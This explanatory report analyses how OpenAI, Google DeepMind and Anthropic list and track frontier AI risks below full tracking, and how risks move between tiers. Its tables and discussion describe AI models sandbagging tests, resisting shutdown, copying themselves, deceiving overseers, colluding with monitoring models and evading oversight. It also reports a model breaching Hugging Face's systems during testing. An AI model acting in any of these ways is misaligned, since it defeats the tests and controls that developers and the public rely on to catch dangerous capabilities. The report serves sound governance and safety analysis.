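# Lists of AI risks that developers monitor but do not fully track

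## Developers' safety frameworks and the lists kept below full tracking

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests its models for and what it does when a model becomes capable enough to pose one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more have since joined them. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept. The frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but the research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes them as a foundation for later regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

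Under most frameworks, a developer either tests for a risk and ties safeguards to the result, or leaves the risk out. A few developers also publish an intermediate list of risks that they say they study or monitor but do not put through the whole procedure. The clearest example is the Research Categories that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added to its framework in April 2025. The five categories include a model copying itself and resisting shutdown, and a model underperforming in safety tests.

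### What full tracking involves

Full tracking means that a developer has defined a capability threshold for a risk, tests each covered model against it, and requires safeguards once a model reaches it. It is based on a threat model, a description of how a capability could lead to a given harm, by whom and through which steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies full tracking to three areas, called Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research.

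OpenAI reserves the framework for severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It handles smaller harms through its other safety work. A Tracked Category must also meet five criteria, including that OpenAI can find or build tests that closely follow the danger.

The threat model at the lower threshold for biological and chemical capability is terrorism. Non-state actors use an AI model's help to make a known biological or chemical weapon, and attacks become more likely and more frequent. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and tests how well a model can supply critical information at each, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work.

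OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) enough help to create a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine could find then does not qualify. A model reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or when it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human involvement if connected to the right equipment.

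OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. Covered models include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any update with an unexpectedly large jump in capability. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders that reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

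If a model has reached High, OpenAI must secure its weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could run without any of OpenAI's protections. It must also have safeguards against misuse in place before release. OpenAI justifies these protections in an internal safeguards report, which matches each way the harm could occur with the measures against it and estimates the remaining risk. The SAG judges whether the protections are enough, and the leadership can accept or reject its advice. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

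OpenAI has acted on these rules. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding testing and adding security controls. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity, and said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. It did not stop all work, but it paused certain training for two weeks after a security incident involving other models, then continued at smaller scale under stricter controls. So a threshold leaves considerable room for judgement, even when the rule includes the word "halt". But it did require OpenAI to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI explained the decision publicly.

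### OpenAI's five Research Categories

OpenAI described the Tracked Categories as established areas with mature evaluations in the blog post accompanying the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A Research Category is an area that could cause or contribute to severe harm but does not meet the criteria for a Tracked Category. The framework lists a "potential response" for each of the five Research Categories.

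| Research Category | What it means | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | The model can carry out a long chain of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, with no human directing it. Where the plan calls for tricking people, it can do that too. | If the model is also at High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require a safeguards report on misalignment. |
| Sandbagging | The model can, and tends to, behave so differently in tests from how it behaves in real use that the test results are invalid. | Find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability. |
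| Autonomous replication and adaptation | The model can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources to keep itself running, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, all without drawing on a capability in a Tracked Category. | Make it a Tracked Category. |
| Undermining safeguards | The model can, and tends to, work against the controls on it, for instance by deceiving people, colluding with the models that oversee it or planting weaknesses in safety code. | If the model is also at High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require the case for its safeguards to hold up against this behaviour. |
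| Nuclear and radiological | The model can meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or develop or gain access to a nuclear one, without detection. | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, since much of the relevant information is classified. |

OpenAI says it may put a capability on this list because the capability needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because it could undermine safeguards that OpenAI relies on elsewhere, even though it does no direct harm. An enabling capability does no severe harm by itself but makes another risk worse or weakens the protections against it. Sandbagging is the clearest example. A model that hides its skill in biology harms nobody by doing so, but its test score is then wrong, and the whole procedure for biological risk starts from that score.

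For each Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, advance the science of measuring the capability, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It does not promise to test every covered model, and it sets no threshold. Some of the responses in the right-hand column of the table are substantial. For misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, the response is a safeguards report, the same kind of document that OpenAI requires for a tracked risk. But OpenAI does not specify how much autonomy a model must show before it requires the report, or how much ability to replicate would make replication a tracked category.

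A promotion moves a risk from an intermediate list to full tracking, and a demotion does the reverse. OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological risk in the same document that removed persuasion from its framework entirely. OpenAI now handles persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI still applied its April 2025 framework to Astra. In August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI wrote that it would revise the framework and that its upcoming models needed a broader approach. In late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI described rules for the training stage as work in progress.

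### Lower thresholds and exploratory thresholds

The word "tracked" means different things in different frameworks. OpenAI uses it for its upper tier, and Microsoft uses it for the capabilities in its main tier. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses it for its lower tier.

The main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model, without mitigation, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a CCL. One TCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches the CBRN CCL when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the TCL when it helps such people enough to create a material risk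 of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm.

DeepMind tests for both levels, and if a model reaches either one, DeepMind must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model externally. The CCL also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, and a recommended level of security for the weights. A TCL is therefore a lower threshold in a system DeepMind already uses, with a definition, a test and a required response. OpenAI's Research Categories have no comparable threshold.

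DeepMind's other TCL, for stealth and situational awareness, shows how much the choice of tier depends on the developer. A model reaches it when it can learn enough about its own deployment, and evade basic oversight well enough, that DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. DeepMind then periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including the risk from high-risk uses of the model inside the company. Much of what this TCL covers is what OpenAI calls undermining safeguards, for which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold, not even a rough one like DeepMind's.

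Google DeepMind has an exploratory critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it when it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point of severe harm. DeepMind calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is young, and warns that it may change the level substantially. The level still has a definition and a recommended standard of security, like the other CCLs for misuse, whereas OpenAI has not set thresholds for its Research Categories.

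OpenAI uses the same label in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and divides that risk into three tiers. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

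At the first of those tiers, a model may subtly underperform in an evaluation when told to. At the second, it can insert hidden flaws that survive expert review. At the third, it can acquire resources and expand its capacity despite active countermeasures. These examples are close to sandbagging, undermining safeguards and autonomous replication, so OpenAI lists these capabilities without thresholds in one document and uses them to help define provisional thresholds in another. It is hard to tell how firmly OpenAI would act on the provisional tiers, since it reserves the right to change them substantially. The legal document also covers manipulation, but OpenAI describes no tiers for it and prefers to rely on monitoring after release.

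### Which developers keep a list

Anthropic is the other developer that has kept a list like OpenAI's. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, set thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. The first CBRN threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic also had a separate list of capabilities that it wanted to investigate before deciding whether they needed their own threshold and safeguards. The only entry was cyber operations.

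Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) sets thresholds for producing known chemical and biological weapons, producing novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for cyber operations. Full tracking at Anthropic is also looser than it was in 2025. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

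Of the other nine developers in METR's survey of twelve, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds by METR's count, so they have no upper tier for a second list to fall below. Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI do have thresholds, but METR reports no second set of risks that any of them has marked for study. This is decent evidence that such lists are rare, though METR was looking for what the policies have in common and could have missed an isolated clause. G42, for example, describes the two risks it monitors, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, as an initial list.

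Some of these companies include in their main tier risks that OpenAI only lists. Magic, which develops coding models, names autonomous replication as one of its four threat models and gives an illustrative capability level for each. Microsoft and Amazon cover nuclear weapons along with chemical and biological ones.

Intermediate lists are also easy to overlook. METR's table of the threat models each policy covers includes OpenAI's three Tracked Categories but omits its five Research Categories. For Anthropic, it lists cyber operations next to CBRN weapons, as if the two had equal standing. Someone relying on the table would wrongly conclude that OpenAI does not address autonomous replication and that Anthropic treated cyberattacks as it treated bioweapons.

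OpenAI says it works on the Research Categories now to be ready for these risks later, possibly by developing them into Tracked Categories. But nothing in the list itself requires OpenAI to take that step, and a risk could stay on the list while models acquire the capability it describes. It is therefore unclear whether such lists lead to full tracking or keep risks from reaching it.

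## The written rules for moving a risk on, up, down or off a list

A complete rule for adding risks to an intermediate list, promoting them, demoting them and removing them would have six elements: a test for entry, the evidence needed to move a risk, a deadline, a named decision-maker, a duty to publish the decision, and a test for exit. OpenAI's rules are the most detailed. They are fairly exact about what qualifies for full tracking, but they are vague about when anyone has to check and contain almost nothing on how a risk moves down.

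### OpenAI's five criteria and two grounds

OpenAI begins with a broad risk assessment, drawing on its own research and advice from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. If it concludes that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide to monitor it" as a Tracked Category or a Research Category, but is not required to do either.

To become a Tracked Category, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

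- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model within the capability area ends in severe harm, as the framework defines it.
- Net new: without frontier AI, and with the tools of about 2021, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with such limited skills.
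- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to repair the situation.

Biological weapons are easy to classify. A novice who gets laboratory help from a model could release a known pathogen and kill thousands of people, so the pathway and severity are clear. OpenAI can test how much help the model gives. If the novice could not have done this with a 2021 search engine, the outcome is net new. The harm is also irreversible, because nobody can undo an outbreak once it has spread.

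A risk must meet all five criteria, so one worse than anything OpenAI tracks could remain untracked because nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI writes that it treats a capability as a Tracked Category if the capability creates a risk that meets all five. Read literally, this makes promotion automatic once OpenAI accepts that a risk meets them, though OpenAI still decides when to look and what to accept as proof.

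A capability that falls short of the criteria for full tracking can still become a Research Category if nobody can yet measure it rigorously or if it is an enabling capability. OpenAI does not say which reason applies to which category, though the reason matters a great deal for whether a category can be promoted.

### Which criterion each risk fails

OpenAI does not say which criterion any of the five Research Categories failed, or which one persuasion failed when OpenAI removed it from the framework. It does give reasons for four of these six risks. The second column of the table below lists OpenAI's own reasons, and the last two columns are inferences from its definitions.

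| Risk | Reason OpenAI states | Criterion that appears to fail (inferred) | Could research alone lead to promotion? (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | The threat model is not mature enough for a Tracked Category. | Measurable. Arguably also severe, because the harm comes through another category, such as cybersecurity. | Perhaps |
| Sandbagging | None specific to this risk. | Severe, because the capability spoils tests but injures nobody directly. | No |
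| Autonomous replication and adaptation | The threat model is not mature enough for a Tracked Category. | Measurable, and perhaps plausible. | Yes |
| Undermining safeguards | None specific to this risk. | Severe, because the harm depends on what the safeguards were holding back. | No |
| Nuclear and radiological | OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. | Measurable. | Only with access to classified information |
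| Persuasion (removed) | It does not fit the criteria, given the framework's definition of severe harm. | Severe, and perhaps instantaneous or irremediable. | Not on the list |

The inference that persuasion fails the severity criterion is fairly safe, since OpenAI cites its definition of severe harm in the same sentence. The inference that it fails the fifth criterion is more of a guess. OpenAI says that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions, which suggests a harm that builds slowly and that people can still remedy.

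Long-range autonomy is the hardest to place. OpenAI says only that the threat model is immature, which points to the first ground. But the harm in OpenAI's definition, such as a cyberattack, is one it already tracks. Long-range autonomy also fits the description of an enabling capability, because OpenAI warns that a model with both this and strong hacking skills could get around sandboxes and monitoring, compromising OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

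More research may never be enough to promote an enabling capability. If OpenAI's researchers invented a perfect test for sandbagging, the capability would become measurable, which would remove the first reason for keeping it on the list. But sandbagging would still lack a threat model of its own that ends in severe harm. OpenAI would have to change its criteria or discover a direct route from sandbagging to severe harm before promoting it.

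A more generous reading would leave the second ground with very little to cover, because it would count indirect causal pathways, and every enabling capability has one. Sandbagging, for example, could lead to thousands of deaths if a model hid its skill in biology, OpenAI released it with weak safeguards, and a terrorist used it.

OpenAI seems to have read the criteria generously once. AI self-improvement is a Tracked Category, and much of its harm is also indirect. OpenAI describes the danger at the Critical threshold as faster AI research making new capabilities and risks emerge more quickly than its oversight can handle. In explaining why it tracks self-improvement, OpenAI called the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and said it has separate tests for it. On severity, it said only that the consequences could be severely harmful and hard to predict. It isn't obvious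 why speeding up other risks would count as severe harm but hiding them would not. There may be a good reason, such as runaway acceleration being harder to reverse than a bad test result, but OpenAI does not give one.

OpenAI lists promotion as the response only for autonomous replication. The other four responses change how OpenAI tests or protects a model. OpenAI says that both long-range autonomy and replication "could qualify in the future", but in its table of responses it promises only to decide how long-range autonomy should influence its governance as the category matures, including by setting milestones for deployment safeguards.

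Even for replication, OpenAI does not say whether the promotion would happen when a good test becomes available, when a model shows the ability, or for some other reason. If OpenAI waited for the ability, it would be writing the threshold after a model had reached it, which defeats much of the purpose of having one. The definition of replication also excludes cases that draw on a capability in a Tracked Category. A model that spread by breaking into servers would be using cyber capability, so OpenAI could treat it as a cybersecurity matter without promoting replication. Hacking is one of the more obvious ways for a model to acquire computers, so this exclusion might remove many of the realistic cases.

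### From periodic review to the chief executive

OpenAI makes three promises on each Research Category, covering threat models, better measurement and public summaries. It also promises to review the latest findings "periodically". The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives the results and judges whether there is "sufficient evidence" to recommend a change to OpenAI's internal practices or to the framework.

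OpenAI does not define sufficient evidence. The term most naturally means evidence that a capability now meets all five criteria, but OpenAI does not connect the two passages. The SAG can also recommend a change in internal practice without moving the category. Its work on Tracked Categories is much more constrained. It starts from the preset test scores, then finds that a model has crossed the threshold, finds that it has not, or asks for deeper research. Research Categories have no comparable set of scores or findings.

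A promotion would probably begin with OpenAI's researchers building a reliable test for, for example, autonomous replication and reporting it at the next periodic review. If the SAG found the evidence sufficient, it would recommend a new Tracked Category to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates), who would accept or reject the recommendation. If leadership accepted, OpenAI would still have to write the capability thresholds and corresponding safeguards, and the SAG would have to approve the threat model.

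This process can stall at several points without OpenAI breaking any rule. The next review has no set date, the SAG can ask for more evidence, and the leadership can reject its recommendation. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning internally, but it does not promise to publish recommendations that the leadership rejected, so people outside the company might never learn that the SAG had wanted to promote a risk.

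The SAG is also not very independent of the leadership it advises. The leadership appoints its members for renewable one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The leadership can also act without the SAG, so the chief executive could promote a risk without waiting for the group, or block a promotion. The main check is the board of directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, OpenAI may ask the SAG to handle a report urgently, but it does not have to.

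The closest thing to a deadline is OpenAI's promise to review the whole framework at least once a year and potentially update it. OpenAI published the framework on 15 April 2025, so a review was due by April 2026. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, it gave no date and did not mention the Research Categories. The rule does not require OpenAI to change anything or to announce a review, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reviewed the framework and left the list unchanged or did no review.

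OpenAI also said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level of capability. In September 2026 it announced that its model Astra had reached that level, and it had not yet updated the framework. OpenAI had not promised the update, but the five Research Categories had no firmer date for review.

OpenAI has stricter rules for changing its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, than for changing its Preparedness Framework. It lists who may propose an update to the legal document, including the SAG, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. OpenAI assesses that document at least every twelve months and publishes material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. It makes no such promise about reasons or dates for the Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI does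 not say what would turn the legal document's exploratory tiers for loss of control into firm ones.

### What OpenAI does only for Tracked Categories

The two lists differ most in testing and disclosure. The framework applies to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that an existing safeguards report does not cover. Research Categories have no thresholds, so a new model's skill at sandbagging or replication cannot by itself bring the model under the framework. This may not matter much for the most capable models, because OpenAI covers every frontier model it plans to release. But the automated tests that OpenAI must run on covered models are for the Tracked Categories.

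For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations for each Tracked Category and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is beyond a High threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. It can redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. For Research Categories, it promises to share summaries of its findings "where feasible", but doesn't tie them to a particular model or release. A model's published results could still include a finding about a Research Category, because OpenAI also promises to disclose any other context that was decisive in its decision to deploy, though it judges for itself what counts as decisive.

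OpenAI also promises third-party evaluation only for tracked capabilities. Even there the promise is weak, because OpenAI will work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a deployment needs deeper testing and such evaluation is available and feasible. It can invite outsiders to test for sandbagging or replication, but no rule requires it to.

If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before it has formally decided that the model has crossed it. Research Categories have no thresholds, so OpenAI has no equivalent signal to start work on safeguards for them.

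A Research Category can still affect decisions about a Tracked Category. When a safeguards report has to address misalignment, OpenAI can argue that the model cannot act autonomously, and it lists tests of long-range autonomy, a Research Category, as possible support for that claim. A capability with no required test of its own can therefore become part of the evidence for releasing a dangerous model. Under the written rules, the amount of testing depends on which argument OpenAI chooses to make.

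These differences affect promotion because a risk has to be measurable to move up, and the best way to learn how to measure a risk is to test successive models and check whether the results are meaningful. OpenAI guarantees such repeated testing only for risks that have already moved up. It also promises to invest in evaluations for Research Categories, which reduces this circularity, but it does not say how much it will invest or how often it will use the results.

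### How Google adds a level

Someone must argue for each promotion of a risk from OpenAI's Research Categories, but most movement between Google's levels needs no decision about the risk. As models get better at helping with CBRN weapons, for example, they pass Google's Tracked Capability Level (TCL) and then its Critical Capability Level (CCL).

Google still has to decide whether to add a level or a new area of risk. It says it considers a wide range of risks in its research and keeps assessing whether significant or severe ones could arise outside the areas it covers. It may add TCLs for further risks "as our threat modeling develops". This wording doesn't specify how far the modelling has to develop, or how Google would choose between, say, a TCL for cyberattacks and one for manipulation, neither of which exists in the April 2026 version.

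Google has a clearer method for CCLs. It identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines the CCL as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to follow them. Enabling capabilities can qualify. For example, Google sets CCLs for automated AI research, which it describes as a possible risk factor for several routes to severe harm, including misuse and misalignment. It also has a TCL for stealth and situational awareness. None of these levels requires a capability that directly injures anyone. Google has written thresholds for the same kind of capability as sandbagging, which suggests that the wording of OpenAI's criteria is the obstacle to moving sandbagging up OpenAI's list.

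Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own compliance with it, has become materially inadequate. The review draws on Google's compliance record, outside research, information from industry forums and test results. Google may then update its areas of risk and its levels, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which the rule does not name, examine the new version. Google published four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, never more than nine months apart. By September 2026, OpenAI had gone more than sixteen months without replacing its own framework.

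Google attaches weaker duties to TCLs, the lower level, than to CCLs. For CCLs, it sets alert thresholds to flag when a model may reach one before the next full assessment. It describes no alert thresholds for TCLs, although it tests how close a model is to a TCL. If a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments where this would help. It has no matching aim for TCLs. Even for CCLs, this aim is narrower than what OpenAI promises to publish about its Tracked Categories, because it covers sharing with governments rather than the public.

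Google does not say what would end the exploratory status of its critical capability level for manipulation, or what evidence would justify dropping a level. Its version history describes each change in a line or two. In the April 2026 entry, for instance, Google says it merged its exploratory area for misalignment into one that also covers automated AI research, but gives no reason.

### Anthropic's capabilities under investigation

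Anthropic's 2025 list was for serious potential risks whose thresholds and safeguards were still unclear, a test similar to OpenAI's first ground for listing a risk. Anthropic's rules had no ground for listing enabling capabilities.

Anthropic uses a different standard for adding a risk to its list. It considered adding highly persuasive AI but decided that it did not understand the capability well enough to include it in its commitments. OpenAI, by contrast, treats a need for more research as a reason to list a risk. Both positions are coherent, so you can't infer much about which risks a developer will list from the fact that it has a list.

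Anthropic promised more for cyber operations, the only risk on its list, than OpenAI promises for Research Categories in general. It said it would consult experts, consider limiting who could use models with advanced cyber skills, and test for the capability. It would document important results alongside its capability reports, and it hoped to publish updates about every six months. The promise to test had a large loophole, because Anthropic could test either before or after deployment. It aimed to determine the threshold and safeguards in a future version of the policy, but gave no date for that version.

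Anthropic also described a way for the investigation to end without promotion. It wrote that by the time models gained the capability, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar capabilities. This is the closest any of the rules comes to a test for taking a risk off a list. But Anthropic did not say how strong the evidence would have to be, or whether it would explain its conclusion.

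Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy left out the list. Anthropic promises to record differences between versions in the new policy's changelog. The two-sentence entry for the rewrite describes it as comprehensive and links to a separate explanation, but does not mention the list. Anthropic (2026) summarises the next three versions on its policy page, and none of those summaries mentions a new list.

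The rewritten policy does improve on two other elements. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must include the criteria the company used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. Anthropic therefore has to explain its choices regularly, although the policy doesn't specify what the criteria should be. The policy also says clearly who can change it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board must then approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance, whereas at OpenAI the chief executive can decide and the board may step in.

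### The missing deadlines and the missing way down

The table measures the three sets of rules against the six elements. Anthropic's column describes the 2025 list, except where it says otherwise.

| Element | OpenAI's Research Categories | Google's TCLs | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Two grounds for entry, and five criteria for promotion | A significant risk that may appear below a CCL, with no test for which risks get a TCL | Serious potential risk, but unclear threshold and safeguards |
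| Evidence needed | "Sufficient evidence", undefined | Further threat modelling, with no standard | Ongoing assessment, with no standard |
| Deadline | None for any category; yearly review of the whole framework | None for a new level; yearly review of the whole framework | None; a hope of updates every six months |
| Decider | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the SAG; the board can reverse | Governance bodies that the rule does not name | Board approval for policy changes, under the 2026 version |
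| Publication | Summaries of findings where feasible | No disclosure duty specific to TCLs | Important results documented, and updates hoped for |
| Exit test | None | None | Partial: evidence that stronger safeguards are unnecessary |

None of the three developers set a deadline for deciding about a particular risk. A developer can set a date by which it must promote a risk, remove it, or explain why it is leaving it in place, even though nobody can schedule the discovery of a good test for sandbagging. It could also tie the decision to an event. Anthropic tied other decisions to events in its 2025 policy. For any threshold it identified, it promised to describe the required safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold. It had also promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved up to a stronger set of safeguards. It applied neither promise to the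 capability it was still investigating.

OpenAI's rules also tie some actions to events. For example, a model reaching High triggers the misalignment report for long-range autonomy. The rules don't require OpenAI to reconsider at that point whether long-range autonomy belongs on the list, although it would be a natural time to do so.

The rules for moving a risk down are even less detailed. OpenAI's five criteria for Tracked Categories imply that a risk no longer qualifies if it stops meeting any one of them. OpenAI reviews those categories periodically, or when it learns significant new information. It does not say how certain it must be before it demotes one, whether existing safeguards stay in place, or whether it will give notice. Research Categories lack even an implied procedure and have only the general requirement that a capability could cause or contribute to severe harm.

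Using the criteria in reverse can also end full tracking of a risk that has only become harder to measure, because the criteria don't distinguish this from a risk becoming smaller. If the tests for a Tracked Category stopped working, perhaps because models had learned to recognise them, the risk would become less measurable. On a literal reading, it would then no longer qualify for full tracking, just when OpenAI knew least about it. OpenAI has not said that it would act this way, and its rule on sandbagging suggests caution, since one option under that rule is to assume a high estimate of the model's real ability.

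If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI attaches none of these conditions to demoting a whole category, although demotion would remove the threshold and the guaranteed testing as well as the safeguards.

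## The case for keeping a separate list

OpenAI gives only brief reasons for its Research Categories, but they support two arguments. One is that a developer has to understand a risk before it can set a useful threshold for it. The other is that some capabilities should never have their own threshold, because they matter only through their effect on other risks. Google also aims to prepare early, but it uses lower thresholds instead of a list.

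### Preparing before setting a threshold

Laid out in steps, the argument from preparation is:

1. Full tracking is expensive, because of the tests, expert reviews and safeguards it involves.
2. A developer can place a threshold well only if it has a sound threat model and a test that closely follows the harm.
3. Some serious risks have neither yet.
4. If a developer sets thresholds for these risks anyway, it will require safeguards at the wrong time and have less attention left for the risks it understands.
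5. If it leaves them out altogether, its researchers have less reason to study them, and outsiders cannot see what it may track next.
6. So it should name these risks, study them, and set thresholds once the threat models and tests are ready.

OpenAI calls the last step "maturing them to Tracked Categories". On this view the list is a stage that a risk passes through.

Autonomous replication shows why timing is difficult. If OpenAI had set a threshold for it in April 2025, it could have chosen the ability to copy a model's weights to a new server when given the password. A model might do that easily and still be unable to earn money, rent computers or avoid detection, so OpenAI would have required safeguards against a danger that did not exist. It could instead have chosen the ability to survive on the open internet for a month, but nobody can safely run that test, and a model that passed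 it would already be out of control. A good threshold lies between these two, and finding it requires knowing which step is hardest for a model.

Applying safeguards at the wrong time, such as after a false alarm, can waste money and make people somewhat less safe. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors. It also expected the extra checks on Astra to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

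The claim about attention is plausible but harder to check. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Similarly, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had sharpened its Critical Capability Levels to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. Automated tests take little work to repeat once they exist, but laboratory trials and expert red-teaming take nearly as much work each time, and OpenAI now releases models more often. Neither company says how much attention one more tracked risk would take from the others.

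A public list could also help outsiders contribute. OpenAI says it may develop tests for the Research Categories through partnerships, so a university group could use the list to find tests that OpenAI lacks. It is unclear whether many people see the list as a guide for outside work. One critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, put the Research Categories under the heading "Noncentral stuff".

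The main objection is that models may gain a capability before researchers learn to measure it. Uncertainty about a severe risk is usually a reason for more caution, and OpenAI has acted on that principle elsewhere. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It imposed stricter monitoring on the model that day, more than three weeks before concluding that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI says in its legal document that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

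In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, monitoring was not running on the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The breach is evidence both for and against keeping a separate list. Cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category, so full tracking did not prevent the breach. But if OpenAI can misjudge a capability it has studied for years, it is even more likely to misjudge how much time it has left to study an unfamiliar one. The Next Web also reports that in July 2026 OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the framework, which makes it less clear who is researching the listed risks.

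The best reply is that a developer can only "rule out" a level it has defined. OpenAI had a written description of Critical cyber capability and tests that weaker models had failed. The Preparedness Framework has no such description for replication, so the same principle would apply to every model or to none.

This is a good reply, but it justifies a shorter wait than OpenAI's rules allow. A developer can rule out a danger with an easy test that any dangerous model could pass, because a model that fails it is not dangerous in that way. For example, if a model cannot copy itself to a server even when given the password, it probably cannot spread across the internet without help. OpenAI already uses some tests this way, and notes that a model can pass one without having reached the threshold. Researchers can build such a test long before they have the kind OpenAI's criteria demand, which must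 closely follow the harm. A developer could therefore set a rough threshold early and accept some false alarms. A model that fails on purpose would defeat this approach, but it would defeat a more precise test too. The remaining disagreement is about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger.

### Google's lower thresholds

Google reduces the burden of false alarms by requiring less when a model reaches a lower threshold. In a later addition to their post, Flynn and colleagues said that the TCLs would help Google "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". The reasoning is that harm often grows gradually with capability, and a developer can scale its response to match. If a lower threshold is badly placed, the developer has to do an unnecessary review but doesn't have to impose its full safeguards.

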